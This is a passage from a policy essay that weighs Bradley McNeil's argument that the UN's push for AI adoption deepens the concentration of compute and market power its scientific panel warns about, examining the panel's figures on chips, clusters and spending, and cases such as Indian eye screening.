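# Does the UN's AI agenda deepen the concentration its scientific panel warns about? Bradley McNeil's critique examined

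## McNeil's argument and the UN bodies it concerns

Over the past three years, the United Nations (UN) has set up several bodies to study and discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Experts it appointed warn that a few companies and countries hold most of the power over the technology, but the UN also wants many more countries to use it. Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argued that this goal conflicts with the warning, because the spread of AI that the UN promotes relies on the companies that already dominate the field and so risks making them stronger.

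McNeil is a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada. Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, published his article on 21 July 2026, three weeks after the UN's scientific panel on AI released its first report.

### The terms of the dispute

*Compute* means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. McNeil calls it the defining resource of the AI economy. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes so much compute that very few organisations have managed it. *Concentration* means that a few firms and countries have the compute, data, skilled people and leading models.

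*Diffusion* is the spread of AI use across firms, sectors and countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) distinguishes it from access and adoption. Access means being able to use an AI system, for example through a cloud service. Adoption happens when an organisation works the system into its daily tasks and decisions, and diffusion follows as use spreads, usually unevenly. A ministry that pays for a chatbot its staff never use has access but has not adopted it. McNeil uses "adoption" and "diffusion" more or less interchangeably. The distinction is relevant to his case because adoption requires spending on training, data and reorganised work as well as on cloud contracts, and only part of that money reaches the big technology companies.

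*Dependence* is reliance on a foreign supplier who can set or change the terms of access, or withdraw it. A hospital that runs its scans through a foreign company's cloud depends on that company in this sense, even if the service is cheap and works well. The opposite of dependence is *AI sovereignty*, a state's practical control over the AI systems and infrastructure it relies on.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run locally and adapt. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights and usually sells access as a service. The Panel notes in the United Nations report that the producer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access to it, and that a country using one can keep sensitive data within its borders. But users can also remove safeguards against misuse, and the producer can neither see nor stop this. Open-weight models still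 need chips to run on, so a country that downloads one may avoid depending on the model's developer but still depend on a chip designer or a cloud company. McNeil's article does not discuss open-weight models.

### How the UN bodies came about

Secretary-General António Guterres took the first step by launching a High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report of September 2024, traces the idea to his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. The body had 39 members from government, business, universities and civil society, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, and they served in a personal capacity. McNeil dates *Governing AI for Humanity* to 2023, which fits the interim version rather than the final one.

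On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that all 193 member states adopted the Compact, committing themselves to closer cooperation on AI. They also decided to create a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental forum. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel directly to a recommendation from the Advisory Body.

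Member states took almost another year to agree how the two bodies would work. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members on three-year terms, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its tasks include helping to close digital divides, easing access to AI applications and building high-performance computing capacity in developing countries. So the interest in spreading AI that McNeil finds throughout the UN's work comes partly from member states' instructions.

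The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 from a list that Guterres recommended. The United States forced a recorded vote, which went 117 to 2. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarizes the debate. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), wanted a guarantee that those countries would have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. McNeil worries about these governments' dependence, and they were asking for more AI capacity.

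The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027. The United Nations (2026) had announced the Dialogue in June, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a news item from CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. CADE lists the recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. The list omits market concentration, which fits McNeil's reading,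 but a news item's list of themes is weak evidence of what the delegations discussed.

McNeil published two weeks after the Dialogue. His term "the UN" covers the Secretary-General, two groups of experts who served in a personal capacity, and 193 governments. Contradiction is a much more serious charge against one author than against several. If the Panel warns about concentration and the governments promote adoption, they may just disagree. The Panel also states in its report that the text does not represent the UN's views. But McNeil finds both the warning and the promotion in that report, so pointing out that the UN is made up of separate bodies answers only part of his case.

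### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A handful of companies in a handful of countries hold the compute, data, talent and leading models.
2. The UN wants countries everywhere, and especially in the poorer regions that make up the Global South, to take up AI quickly for the sake of health, education, food security and economic growth.
3. On present terms, countries can do this only with capital, hardware and expertise from the companies that already dominate.
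4. The more a country builds on what those companies supply, the more it depends on them.
5. The UN's agenda therefore reinforces the concentration that its own experts warn about.

McNeil's best example illustrates the third and fourth steps. A government might attract private investment and have a domestic firm build a data centre on home soil, yet still end up with Nvidia chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models. The country would have more AI capacity, but the state might have no more control over AI than before. He applies the same reasoning to the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed as a way to build capacity in countries that lack it. If technology companies make in-kind contributions to the fund, such as free computing time or training courses, the recipients may become more dependent on them.

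The argument is weakest between its fourth and fifth steps, because dependence on a supplier is not the same as market concentration. Suppose one company makes 80 of every 100 AI chips sold, and a group of countries new to AI buys another 100 chips, 80 of them from that company. The company's revenue grows and the new buyers now rely on it, but its market share is still 80 percent. McNeil needs a further mechanism to show that concentration increases. For example, the extra revenue might pay for research that smaller rivals cannot match, or customers who have built their systems around one supplier might find it too expensive to leave, which would shut out competitors later. Both mechanisms are plausible, but McNeil doesn't develop either.

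McNeil also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the UN. According to the Panel's UN report, more than a billion people already use conversational AI every week, and the companies found most of those users without the UN's help. The UN's agenda could increase concentration, as McNeil fears, and still account for very little of the increase.

McNeil wants the UN to acknowledge that spreading AI and challenging concentration are fundamentally different objectives. He is right that they differ, but a government can pursue different objectives at the same time, as it does when it extends the electricity grid and regulates the power company. His conclusion requires the stronger claim that the objectives conflict. He comes close to claiming this when he writes that rapid global adoption necessarily brings more users and more private investment into an economy that the largest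 companies dominate. Whether it necessarily does depends on how much room there is for other suppliers, public compute and open-weight models.

### How strong the claim is

According to the headline, the UN's vision "entrenches" concentration. In the article itself McNeil is mostly more careful. The UN "risks reinforcing" existing market structures, the arrangements it favours "threaten to reinforce" reliance on foreign infrastructure, and its agenda "may remain caught" in a cycle of criticising concentrated power while reproducing it. He drops the caution at least once, when he describes the UN as advancing a model of development that "reinforces" the dominant corporations. Still, the hedged version is the one he argues for, and it is the fairer one to test. (Editors often write headlines.)

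The two versions need different evidence. Showing that the UN entrenches concentration requires evidence that the leading companies' position has hardened and that UN action helped to harden it. In July 2026 there was hardly anything to measure, because the Global Fund was a proposal, the Dialogue had met once, and the Panel had issued one preliminary report. Showing that the UN risks entrenching concentration requires only a believable route from the policy to the harm and a lack of safeguards along the way. But that claim is almost impossible to refute, since any purchase from a dominant supplier carries some risk of dependence, so it is more useful to ask how large the risk is and what would reduce it.

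### The pattern since 2019, and McNeil's research

McNeil supports his main argument with two further claims. The first is that the Panel's report continues an approach the UN has taken since 2019, which treats AI adoption as a precondition for development and digital inclusion, and favours private investment, cross-border data flows and the growth of AI in emerging markets. The second is that the UN avoids structural reform. He credits the Panel with addressing the political economy of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did, but objects that it recommends nothing that would directly redistribute control over compute, data, talent and frontier development.

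For the pattern since 2019, McNeil relies on his own study of how the UN talks about AI governance. His work on that subject appeared in the journal *Critical Policy Studies*, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page. In the article he gives the study's conclusion but doesn't explain which documents he covered or how he chose and read them. Readers of the article therefore have to take the pattern on trust or check it against the UN's texts.

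The study fits the rest of McNeil's work. He is a PhD candidate in communication, new media and cultural studies, and his departmental profile at McMaster University, *Brad McNeil*, describes his research on governance frameworks from bodies such as the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. He holds a doctoral fellowship from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, according to Policy Options. He also works on TechLobby, a project on how technology companies lobby the Canadian federal government.

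McNeil's method is clearer in a set of his slides on the website of Brock University, in Ontario. In *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, he asks how large technology companies take over the language of rights and constitutional limits inside international organisations. He takes the OECD's 2019 AI Principles as his case, examining who sat on the expert groups and drafting committees, what companies submitted to consultations, and which ideas ended up in the principles. He concludes that the companies are engaged in "constitutionalist theatre". This work is separate from the UN study and proves nothing about the UN, but it shows his expectation that international bodies tend to adopt a way of talking about AI that suits the largest firms.

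This kind of research can show how an institution frames a problem and whose vocabulary it has adopted, but not what happens to Nvidia's market share when Kenya or Peru builds a data centre.

### What would count as a test

Some of McNeil's claims are about the contents of documents, so careful reading can settle whether the Panel advocates the *rapid* global diffusion of AI, whether the worry about concentration largely dropped out of the Compact, as he says, and whether the Panel recommended any redistribution of control. But the Panel's silence about reform would be weak evidence of reluctance, because its reports are meant to be non-prescriptive under the resolution that created it.

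Other claims are about cause and effect, such as that private investment deepens dependence, or that in-kind gifts to a fund would tie recipients to the givers. Whether these are true doesn't depend on what UN officials have written. Testing them requires evidence about who owns the data centres, what the contracts allow, how hard it is to switch suppliers, and what has happened to countries that tried.

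McNeil grants that the UN cannot pass binding measures to redistribute control over AI. He wants it at least to confront the contradiction he describes, and ideally to imagine forms of governance that would redistribute control over the infrastructure. The UN could do the first in a few awkward paragraphs. Redistributing control would require powers that others hold, and a judgement about what countries should accept in the meantime. McNeil does not ask poorer countries to hold off on AI until the market is less concentrated. Faster adoption may strengthen the dominant companies, but slower adoption could delay benefits such as one the Panel describes in the United Nations report. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

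## What the Panel found about concentration

McNeil and the UN Panel agree on the first step of his argument, that a few companies in a few countries hold most of what is needed to build advanced AI. The Panel names computing power, data and engineering talent as the three main inputs. Access to existing frontier models is becoming a fourth, because developers increasingly use one generation of models to help build the next. The Panel attributes the concentration mainly to economies of scale, since only a handful of organisations can assemble the compute that the most powerful systems require. Its report gives figures for suppliers, models and compute, but none for data or talent.

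### Suppliers, models and money

Concentration is highest in the production of chips. The Panel lists three stages at which a single company has 80 percent or more of the world market. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs AI chips. The top three companies together have more than 60 percent of the market at three other stages, which are high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that feeds an AI processor), cloud computing, and the sale of access to AI models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The Panel took these shares from a 2025 OECD paper on competition.

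A combined share of 60 percent could mean three companies of similar size or one large company and two small ones, and the Panel doesn't say which. Some of this concentration is older than the current AI boom. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68 percent of the world cloud market in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

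For models, the Panel uses counts from Stanford University's AI Index. US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The US share is 55 percent, much lower than its share of compute. But a minor release counts the same as a model with hundreds of millions of users, so these counts are a poor guide to market power.

Private firms produced 91 percent of that year's notable models. This figure shows that businesses have overtaken universities and governments, but it would be the same whether five companies made the models or fifty. The Panel concludes from it only that private firms now make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards, access and release.

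The spending figures cover five American hyperscalers, companies with very large data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. By the Panel's account, their capital expenditure rose from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, about three times what the rest of the world spends. Capital expenditure covers all long-lived assets, including Amazon's warehouses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, gives a lower figure of $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies, about two thirds of the almost $1 trillion spent worldwide. The Panel's comparison implies a share of three quarters.

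The Panel's revenue figures are for a different group, the companies that develop AI models. Their combined annualised revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026. Annualised revenue scales up recent sales to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds actual sales over the past twelve months. Anthropic, at $47 billion, and OpenAI, at $25 billion, accounted for nearly all of the 2026 total, but the Panel's chart names only five developers and leaves out Google.

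### Where the 75 percent figure comes from

The Panel's best-known statistic is that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. A cluster is a large group of chips that work together as one computer. The figures come from Pilz and colleagues, some of whom work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

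The researchers searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and went through existing lists of large computers. Epoch AI used a language model to pick out candidate systems from the articles, and people then looked up each system's chips, owner and location. A system qualified if, when it started running, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

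That rule makes the Panel's phrase "500 largest-known" a little misleading, because the dataset contains about 500 systems that were large for their day. The leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, was more than 50 times as powerful as the leader of 2019, so a machine that only just qualified in 2019 would have had less than one five-thousandth of the power of Colossus.

Pilz and colleagues also estimate that the collection covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and they probably found government machines more easily than corporate ones because governments publish more. They warn that one additional system could noticeably change the overall distribution, but they consider the country shares reliable, having checked them against other data.

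China's share is the least certain. It climbed to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and then fell, but the researchers can't tell whether this change was real or reflects gaps in their data. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's Chinese figures as lower bounds. The size of the American lead depends on the unit. It is about five to one for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, it is nearly eight to one (850,000 against 110,000), because that conversion counts chips for more if they can also work with shorter, faster 8-bit numbers.

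These qualifications tend to disappear as people repeat the figure. The Panel's summary omits the word "known" and refers to the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. At the UN press briefing to launch the report on 1 July, a reporter from the Italian news agency ANSA said that the United States and China "control" roughly 90 percent of global AI computing power, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Pilz and colleagues measured where the machines are, which doesn't establish who controls them. A Brazilian firm can rent chips in Virginia through a cloud service, and an American firm can own a cluster in Malaysia.

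Epoch has since retired the dataset. Its newer estimate uses customs records and domestic production data to track where AI chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, as of October 2026, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese share uncertain. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. But the American share is close to the Panel's figure even though the method is completely different, which is good reason to believe that the United States has around three quarters of the world's AI compute.

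### Firms and countries

The Panel lists market concentration and geographical concentration separately, but treats them as one when it discusses the harms. McNeil also treats them as one. They often coincide, because the largest firms are mostly American, but one can occur without the other. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States, but each is owned by a different company (SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft). In the chip supply chain, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominate their own stage, but they are based in three different parts of the world.

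The two kinds of concentration have also changed at different speeds. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 70 percent of AI supercomputer performance at the start of 2019 and about 75 percent in March 2025. Over the same period, the share owned by private companies rose from less than 40 percent to about 80 percent. The most powerful system in 2019 was Summit, at a US government laboratory, and by 2025 it was Colossus, owned by a private company.

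Epoch AI estimates that the five companies in the Panel's spending chart owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate is based on chip purchases since 2022 and misses some owners, but it is better evidence of a trend than most of the Panel's own figures, which each cover a single year. The increase came before the Panel had any members, so the Panel's work cannot have caused it. But it does suggest that countries following the UN's advice to adopt AI will be buying from a concentrated market.

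The owners of the compute are often not the companies that build the best-known models. Many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on the five hyperscalers for compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

A remedy for one kind of concentration may do nothing about the other. Suppose an American court split Amazon's cloud business into three competing companies. Customers might get lower prices, but all three companies would be American, and Kenya's government would depend on foreign suppliers as much as before. If Microsoft built data centres in thirty more countries, AI compute would be spread more evenly across countries, but Microsoft's market share would stay the same or grow. McNeil gives a similar example, in which a country builds a national data centre and fills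 it with Nvidia chips.

Governments have power over AI even if they own none of it. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China, and Pilz and colleagues note that it could also cut off foreign projects that threatened its lead. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said the US government had withdrawn two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and allowed them back only the night before. More competition among American developers would not take this power away from the US government.

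### The harms the Panel expects

The Panel's first economic worry is that dominant firms can charge *rents*, which are payments above what a supplier needs to stay in business. It adds that companies outside the AI industry also pay them. A bank that buys an AI service may be covering the profit margins of the model developer, the cloud company and the chip designer, even if it never deals with them directly. This harm comes from concentration among firms, and competition could reduce it. The Panel does not estimate the size of the rents.

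The loss of tax revenue would be less direct. Many governments rely heavily on taxing wages. If AI takes over people's work, less of a country's income will be wages and more will be profits, many of which will go to companies in a few other countries. It is still uncertain whether AI will take over that work. The Panel cites a study in which employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, but it also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. It lists the effect of concentration on tax systems among the subjects that may need deeper study.

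On the political side, the Panel warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The report contains a plausible reason to expect this. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, so regulators are badly placed to challenge the companies they depend on for information.

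The Panel also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. It notes that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations and gives them a reason to collect ever more data. The danger would be greatest where privacy law is weak. This warning is a forecast, unlike the evidence on market shares, and the Panel describes no country in which concentrated control of AI has already led to authoritarian rule.

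The harm closest to McNeil's concern is the loss of practical control. The Panel observes that a country relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose its say over standards, safeguards and how well the systems fit local needs. For example, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The Panel describes a hypothetical scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages, which protections designed around other countries' habits might fail to catch. A government without access to the model's inner workings could complain to the developer but could not fix the problem on its own.

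Suppliers could also pressure a country by threatening to withdraw compute. The Panel thinks wider access to compute and regional development would reduce this danger. Competition between suppliers would protect a country only partly. With twenty suppliers instead of three, the country could leave a bad one more easily, but if all twenty answered to the same foreign government, it would still be exposed to that government's decisions.

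### What the co-chairs and Guterres said at the launch

Maria Ressa made concentration one of her three main points at the July briefing, along with the speed of progress and the lack of any guarantee that people can control advanced systems. She warned that very few firms and states now make the choices that matter most for humanity's future, and that the concentration of capability was turning into a concentration of political power. When a Canadian reporter asked what would happen if governments and companies ignored the Panel, she replied that the report documents the problem and the available ways to address it but doesn't recommend what governments should do.

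Yoshua Bengio said that if AI capabilities soon level off, countries everywhere will catch up fairly quickly and the concentration of power will be less of a problem. If capabilities keep growing exponentially, he said, the gap between the haves and the have-nots will probably widen, and economic power, military power and influence over public opinion could become tools of domination. He doubted that countries without advanced models of their own could deal with this individually. The Panel's diagnosis is therefore more conditional than it appears from its statistics, because today's market shares matter much more if the leaders keep pulling ahead.

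Bengio also said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, sovereignty and the concentration of power. So governments had raised concentration before the Global Dialogue, though CADE's list of its main themes does not include market concentration.

António Guterres, who spoke first and left before the questions, addressed concentration indirectly. He warned that the more AI advances without shared rules, "the less say governments and people will have ..." He did not mention the dominant companies or their market share, but he promised to set out proposals soon to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI and share in its rewards.

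## Whether the Panel calls for AI to spread quickly

At the launch, Guterres also said that AI, used well, could be "the most powerful engine for development" (United Nations, 2026). McNeil attributes a stronger view to the Panel itself. He writes that its report "advocates for the rapid global diffusion of AI" to bring benefits in health, education and food security and to raise productivity, especially in the Global South, but he quotes no passage to support this. His charge of contradiction depends on the claim, because a Panel that only warned about concentration would be consistent.

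His wording closely follows the opening of section 2.5 in the United Nations report, where the Panel writes that AI has significant potential to advance development in health, education, food security and economic productivity. In the next sentence, which begins with "However", the Panel writes that to take these opportunities, countries need an enabling environment that suits local institutions, ways of working, users' needs and levels of trust. McNeil keeps the list of sectors but omits this condition. Neither of the Panel's sentences mentions speed.

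In the main text, the Panel uses the word "diffusion" only in one box, where it describes how AI spreads and stresses that the spread is uneven. It often uses "rapid", but mostly to describe technological progress. The rapid action it favours in section 3.4 is international agreement on shared standards, which it thinks could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and between countries.

In its executive summary, the Panel warns that the "rapid, unchecked deployment" of AI at scale carries considerable risks, including harm to users' mental health and difficulty controlling the technology. A South African reporter read out the sentence at the launch and asked whether the world was doing the whole process backwards, according to the United Nations transcript. The warning doesn't fully answer McNeil, because someone can oppose unchecked deployment and still want fast deployment with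 checks. But the Panel doesn't think the checks are ready. It calls methods for evaluating AI underdeveloped, and the institutions that would assess it independently "embryonic".

Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes a blunter joint message from the co-chairs, who wrote that the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated." Guterres complained at the Global Dialogue that companies were deploying AI too fast for anyone, including its builders, to keep up, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

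Governments were keener on adoption. The American official who spoke at the Dialogue emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. McNeil's sentence would be easier to defend if it were about the member states.

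### Private money and new markets

McNeil has better evidence for a related claim, that the Panel expects private companies to supply much of what countries need. In section 2.4 of the United Nations report, on ways to narrow the gap between countries, the Panel writes that local computing and data infrastructure needs significant investment, which need not all be public. To attract private investors, a country would need reliable energy, sites for data centres and clear law on the use of copyrighted material in training. The Panel doesn't say whether the law should permit or restrict that use. A clear ban on training without a licence would also meet the condition, though it probably wouldn't satisfy investors.

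The Panel also suggests that preferential API access and compute credits may help local developers who build on existing models. A compute credit works like a voucher for time on someone else's machines. A start-up in Ghana could use one to build a product it otherwise couldn't afford, but it would be building on the supplier's cloud and would have to start paying once the credit ran out. The Panel doesn't discuss what happens after the credit ends. It makes the suggestion right after recommending open-weight models, which leave the user less dependent on the developer.

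The Panel comes closest to urging adoption when it discusses cybersecurity. AI systems can help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, and the Panel writes that countering malicious use will depend partly on adopting AI for defence, especially in critical infrastructure. Delaying that adoption is clearly risky. But the argument for using AI to protect power grids and hospitals doesn't apply to putting chatbots in schools.

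McNeil overlooks his best evidence, which is in section 2.2. The Panel argues there that better global access to compute, support for regional development and investment in more languages would reduce dependency for "lagging countries". It adds that this would weaken the threat of withdrawing compute, "while opening new markets for suppliers". The Panel therefore presents more customers for the sellers of compute as an advantage of its remedy. Unless market shares in chips and cloud computing change, most of the new business will go to the companies McNeil is worried about.

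The passage is also the Panel's reply to McNeil, who argues that countries become more dependent as they build on what the dominant companies supply. The Panel expects wider access to compute to make them less dependent. Which of them is right depends on the kind of access. If Nvidia stops selling to a country, a university there that owns a cluster of Nvidia chips can keep using it until the chips fail or become obsolete, but one that rents the same chips through a foreign cloud could lose access within hours.

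The Panel doesn't say which kind of access it means, and elsewhere in the report it counts cloud services and APIs as access. It cites no study showing that wider access reduces dependency. It also doesn't say who the suppliers would be, and they could include a new regional cloud company. McNeil can fairly complain that the Panel lists a benefit for dependent countries alongside one for suppliers without asking whether they conflict. But the passage isn't about how fast AI should spread.

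### The steps between access and benefit

The Panel describes how AI affects an economy in a box that follows section 2.4 of the United Nations report. It sets out a chain:

technology → access → adoption → diffusion → economic outcomes

The Panel writes that access to AI creates no economic value by itself. Adoption can stall because upfront costs are high, returns are uncertain, nobody can find a good use for the system, or staff resist it. The spread of AI depends on the resources and institutions of each firm, sector and country, so the economic gains are uneven as well.

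The chain gives little support for adopting AI quickly for its own sake. The Panel points out that electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Computers followed a similar path. Businesses may have to spend heavily on training and reorganisation before their output improves, so a country could adopt AI quickly and still wait years for the benefit.

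The size of the benefit is also unclear. The Panel cites a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1 percent to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. It also cites estimates that AI will raise GDP by 5 to 7 percent over the same period. It concludes that scientists can't yet tell whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies.

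The Indian eye-screening programme shows what the Panel means when it calls benefits conditional. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) draws most of its evidence from a random sample of 4,537 patients at 45 sites in Tamil Nadu. Software examined a photograph of the back of each patient's eye, and specialists then graded the same photographs. The software correctly identified 97 percent of the patients with severe disease. It rated the other four patients as moderate cases, which still got them referred to a clinic. Brant and colleagues estimate from the rate of severe disease in the sample that the programme has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019.

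A referral helps only if a specialist can see the patient. About half of the patients whom the software graded as severe did not have severe disease, and it couldn't grade 21 percent of the photographs, so doctors had many cases to check. The programme could cope because it ran through Aravind Eye Hospitals, which had specialists to examine patients in person or by video link. In a district with no eye doctors, the same software would identify people who might be going blind, but there would be no specialist there to examine them.

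The Panel writes that the programme, together with the existing care network, saved thousands of people from preventable blindness. This is plausible, since half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years and treatment greatly lowers the risk. But Brant and colleagues measured detection and referral, and did not report how many patients received treatment or kept their sight. Many of the researchers work for Google or its sister company Verily, which supplied the software.

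Another Indian study, *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, had much worse results. Field workers with little training went from house to house with handheld cameras and photographed the eyes of 11,199 people with diabetes. The software, which had been developed on photographs of dilated pupils, caught only about 63 percent of the cases that needed a referral. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because this one tested a different product that looked for a wider range of disease, but they suggest that the accuracy of a hospital programme may not carry over to door-to-door screening.

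The Panel doesn't mention Google or Verily when it describes the Aravind programme, its leading example of a health benefit. The programme fits the situation McNeil describes, in which a country gains capacity that runs on an American company's technology. The dependence is limited because the hospitals, doctors and follow-up care are Indian. If Google withdrew the software, Aravind could go back to having people grade the photographs, though it would probably screen fewer patients.

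Fast adoption can also do harm. The United Nations report describes a trial in Türkiye in which nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. An ordinary chatbot improved performance during practice by 48 percent, and a tutoring system that gave guided hints improved it by 127 percent. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, an effect that the guided hints reduced. An education ministry that rushed to give every pupil the ordinary chatbot could therefore reach a high adoption rate while making pupils worse at mathematics.

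For some uses, the Panel in effect advises waiting. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes work until developers have adapted, constrained and tested it for the relevant language and culture.

McNeil could fairly answer that a list of conditions for successful adoption is still a plan for adoption. Better data, trained teachers and working referral systems all make it easier to use more AI, and the Panel spends much more time on how countries can benefit from AI than on whether they might do better without it. This supports McNeil's broader complaint that the UN asks how countries should adopt AI and hardly ever whether they should. It doesn't show that the Panel calls for rapid adoption,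 since most of the conditions take years to meet.

### Exclusion and control

McNeil also writes that although the Panel calls dependency and concentration central challenges, it "treats nations' exclusion from the global AI economy as the problem".

Parts of the United Nations report do read as a call for AI to spread quickly. The Panel opens section 2.4 by defining the AI divide as the gap between those who have access to AI and those who don't. It describes adoption in the Global South as "lagging", which implies that those countries ought to catch up. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

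At the launch, a reporter asked Ressa why the Global South was behind. Ressa replied that this and the concentration of AI were "two sides of the same coin", according to the United Nations transcript. She asked how a country without compute could "come in", and suggested agriculture and medicine as openings. She sees bringing more countries in as part of the answer to both problems, while McNeil thinks it could make concentration worse.

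But the Panel's idea of exclusion covers more than how many people use AI. In the heading of section 2.4, it describes the divide as "not just about access, but about capacity to influence" how AI develops. It counts a country's infrastructure, its skilled people and its government's ability to understand and regulate AI as part of this capacity. Its suggestions include national or regional AI safety institutes and technical experts on loan to regulators. Giving every adult in Malawi a free subscription to an American chatbot would largely close the access gap there, but it wouldn't give Malawi any more influence over the chatbot.

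McNeil himself quotes, with approval, the Panel's warning that countries may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. The Panel could hardly have written that if it thought exclusion was the whole problem. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, similarly said in a press release from the United Nations (2026) that AI will not close divides by itself, and that where skills and institutions are missing it can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

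In section 3.6 of the United Nations report, the Panel addresses ownership as well as influence. It writes that more inclusive AI requires systemic changes, including action on structural imbalances in who "develops, defines, owns, and governs AI systems". McNeil doesn't mention this sentence, which is the closest the Panel comes to his position. The sentence is less radical in context, because the Panel is discussing languages and cultures that AI serves badly, and it goes on to ask for investment, skills and more representative data. It doesn't explain how anyone would change who owns the systems. McNeil's objection that the Panel recommends no direct redistribution of control is therefore still valid, although the Panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

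The Panel is a little more concrete about farming, where it finds that AI lasts best when countries treat it as shared public infrastructure, with clear rules and access for many institutions. Such a system might combine weather, soil and price data to warn farmers of a drought, and no single company would need to own it. But the Panel also says the design should enhance public-private partnerships, so it isn't proposing to keep companies out.

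The Panel wants more countries to have AI capacity, and it accepts that private companies will pay for some of it and profit from it. McNeil describes both positions accurately. He overstates his case when he says that the Panel wants AI to spread rapidly and that its only concern is exclusion. His stronger complaint is that the Panel suggests many ways for countries to join the AI economy but very few to change who owns it.

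## How private investment could deepen dependence

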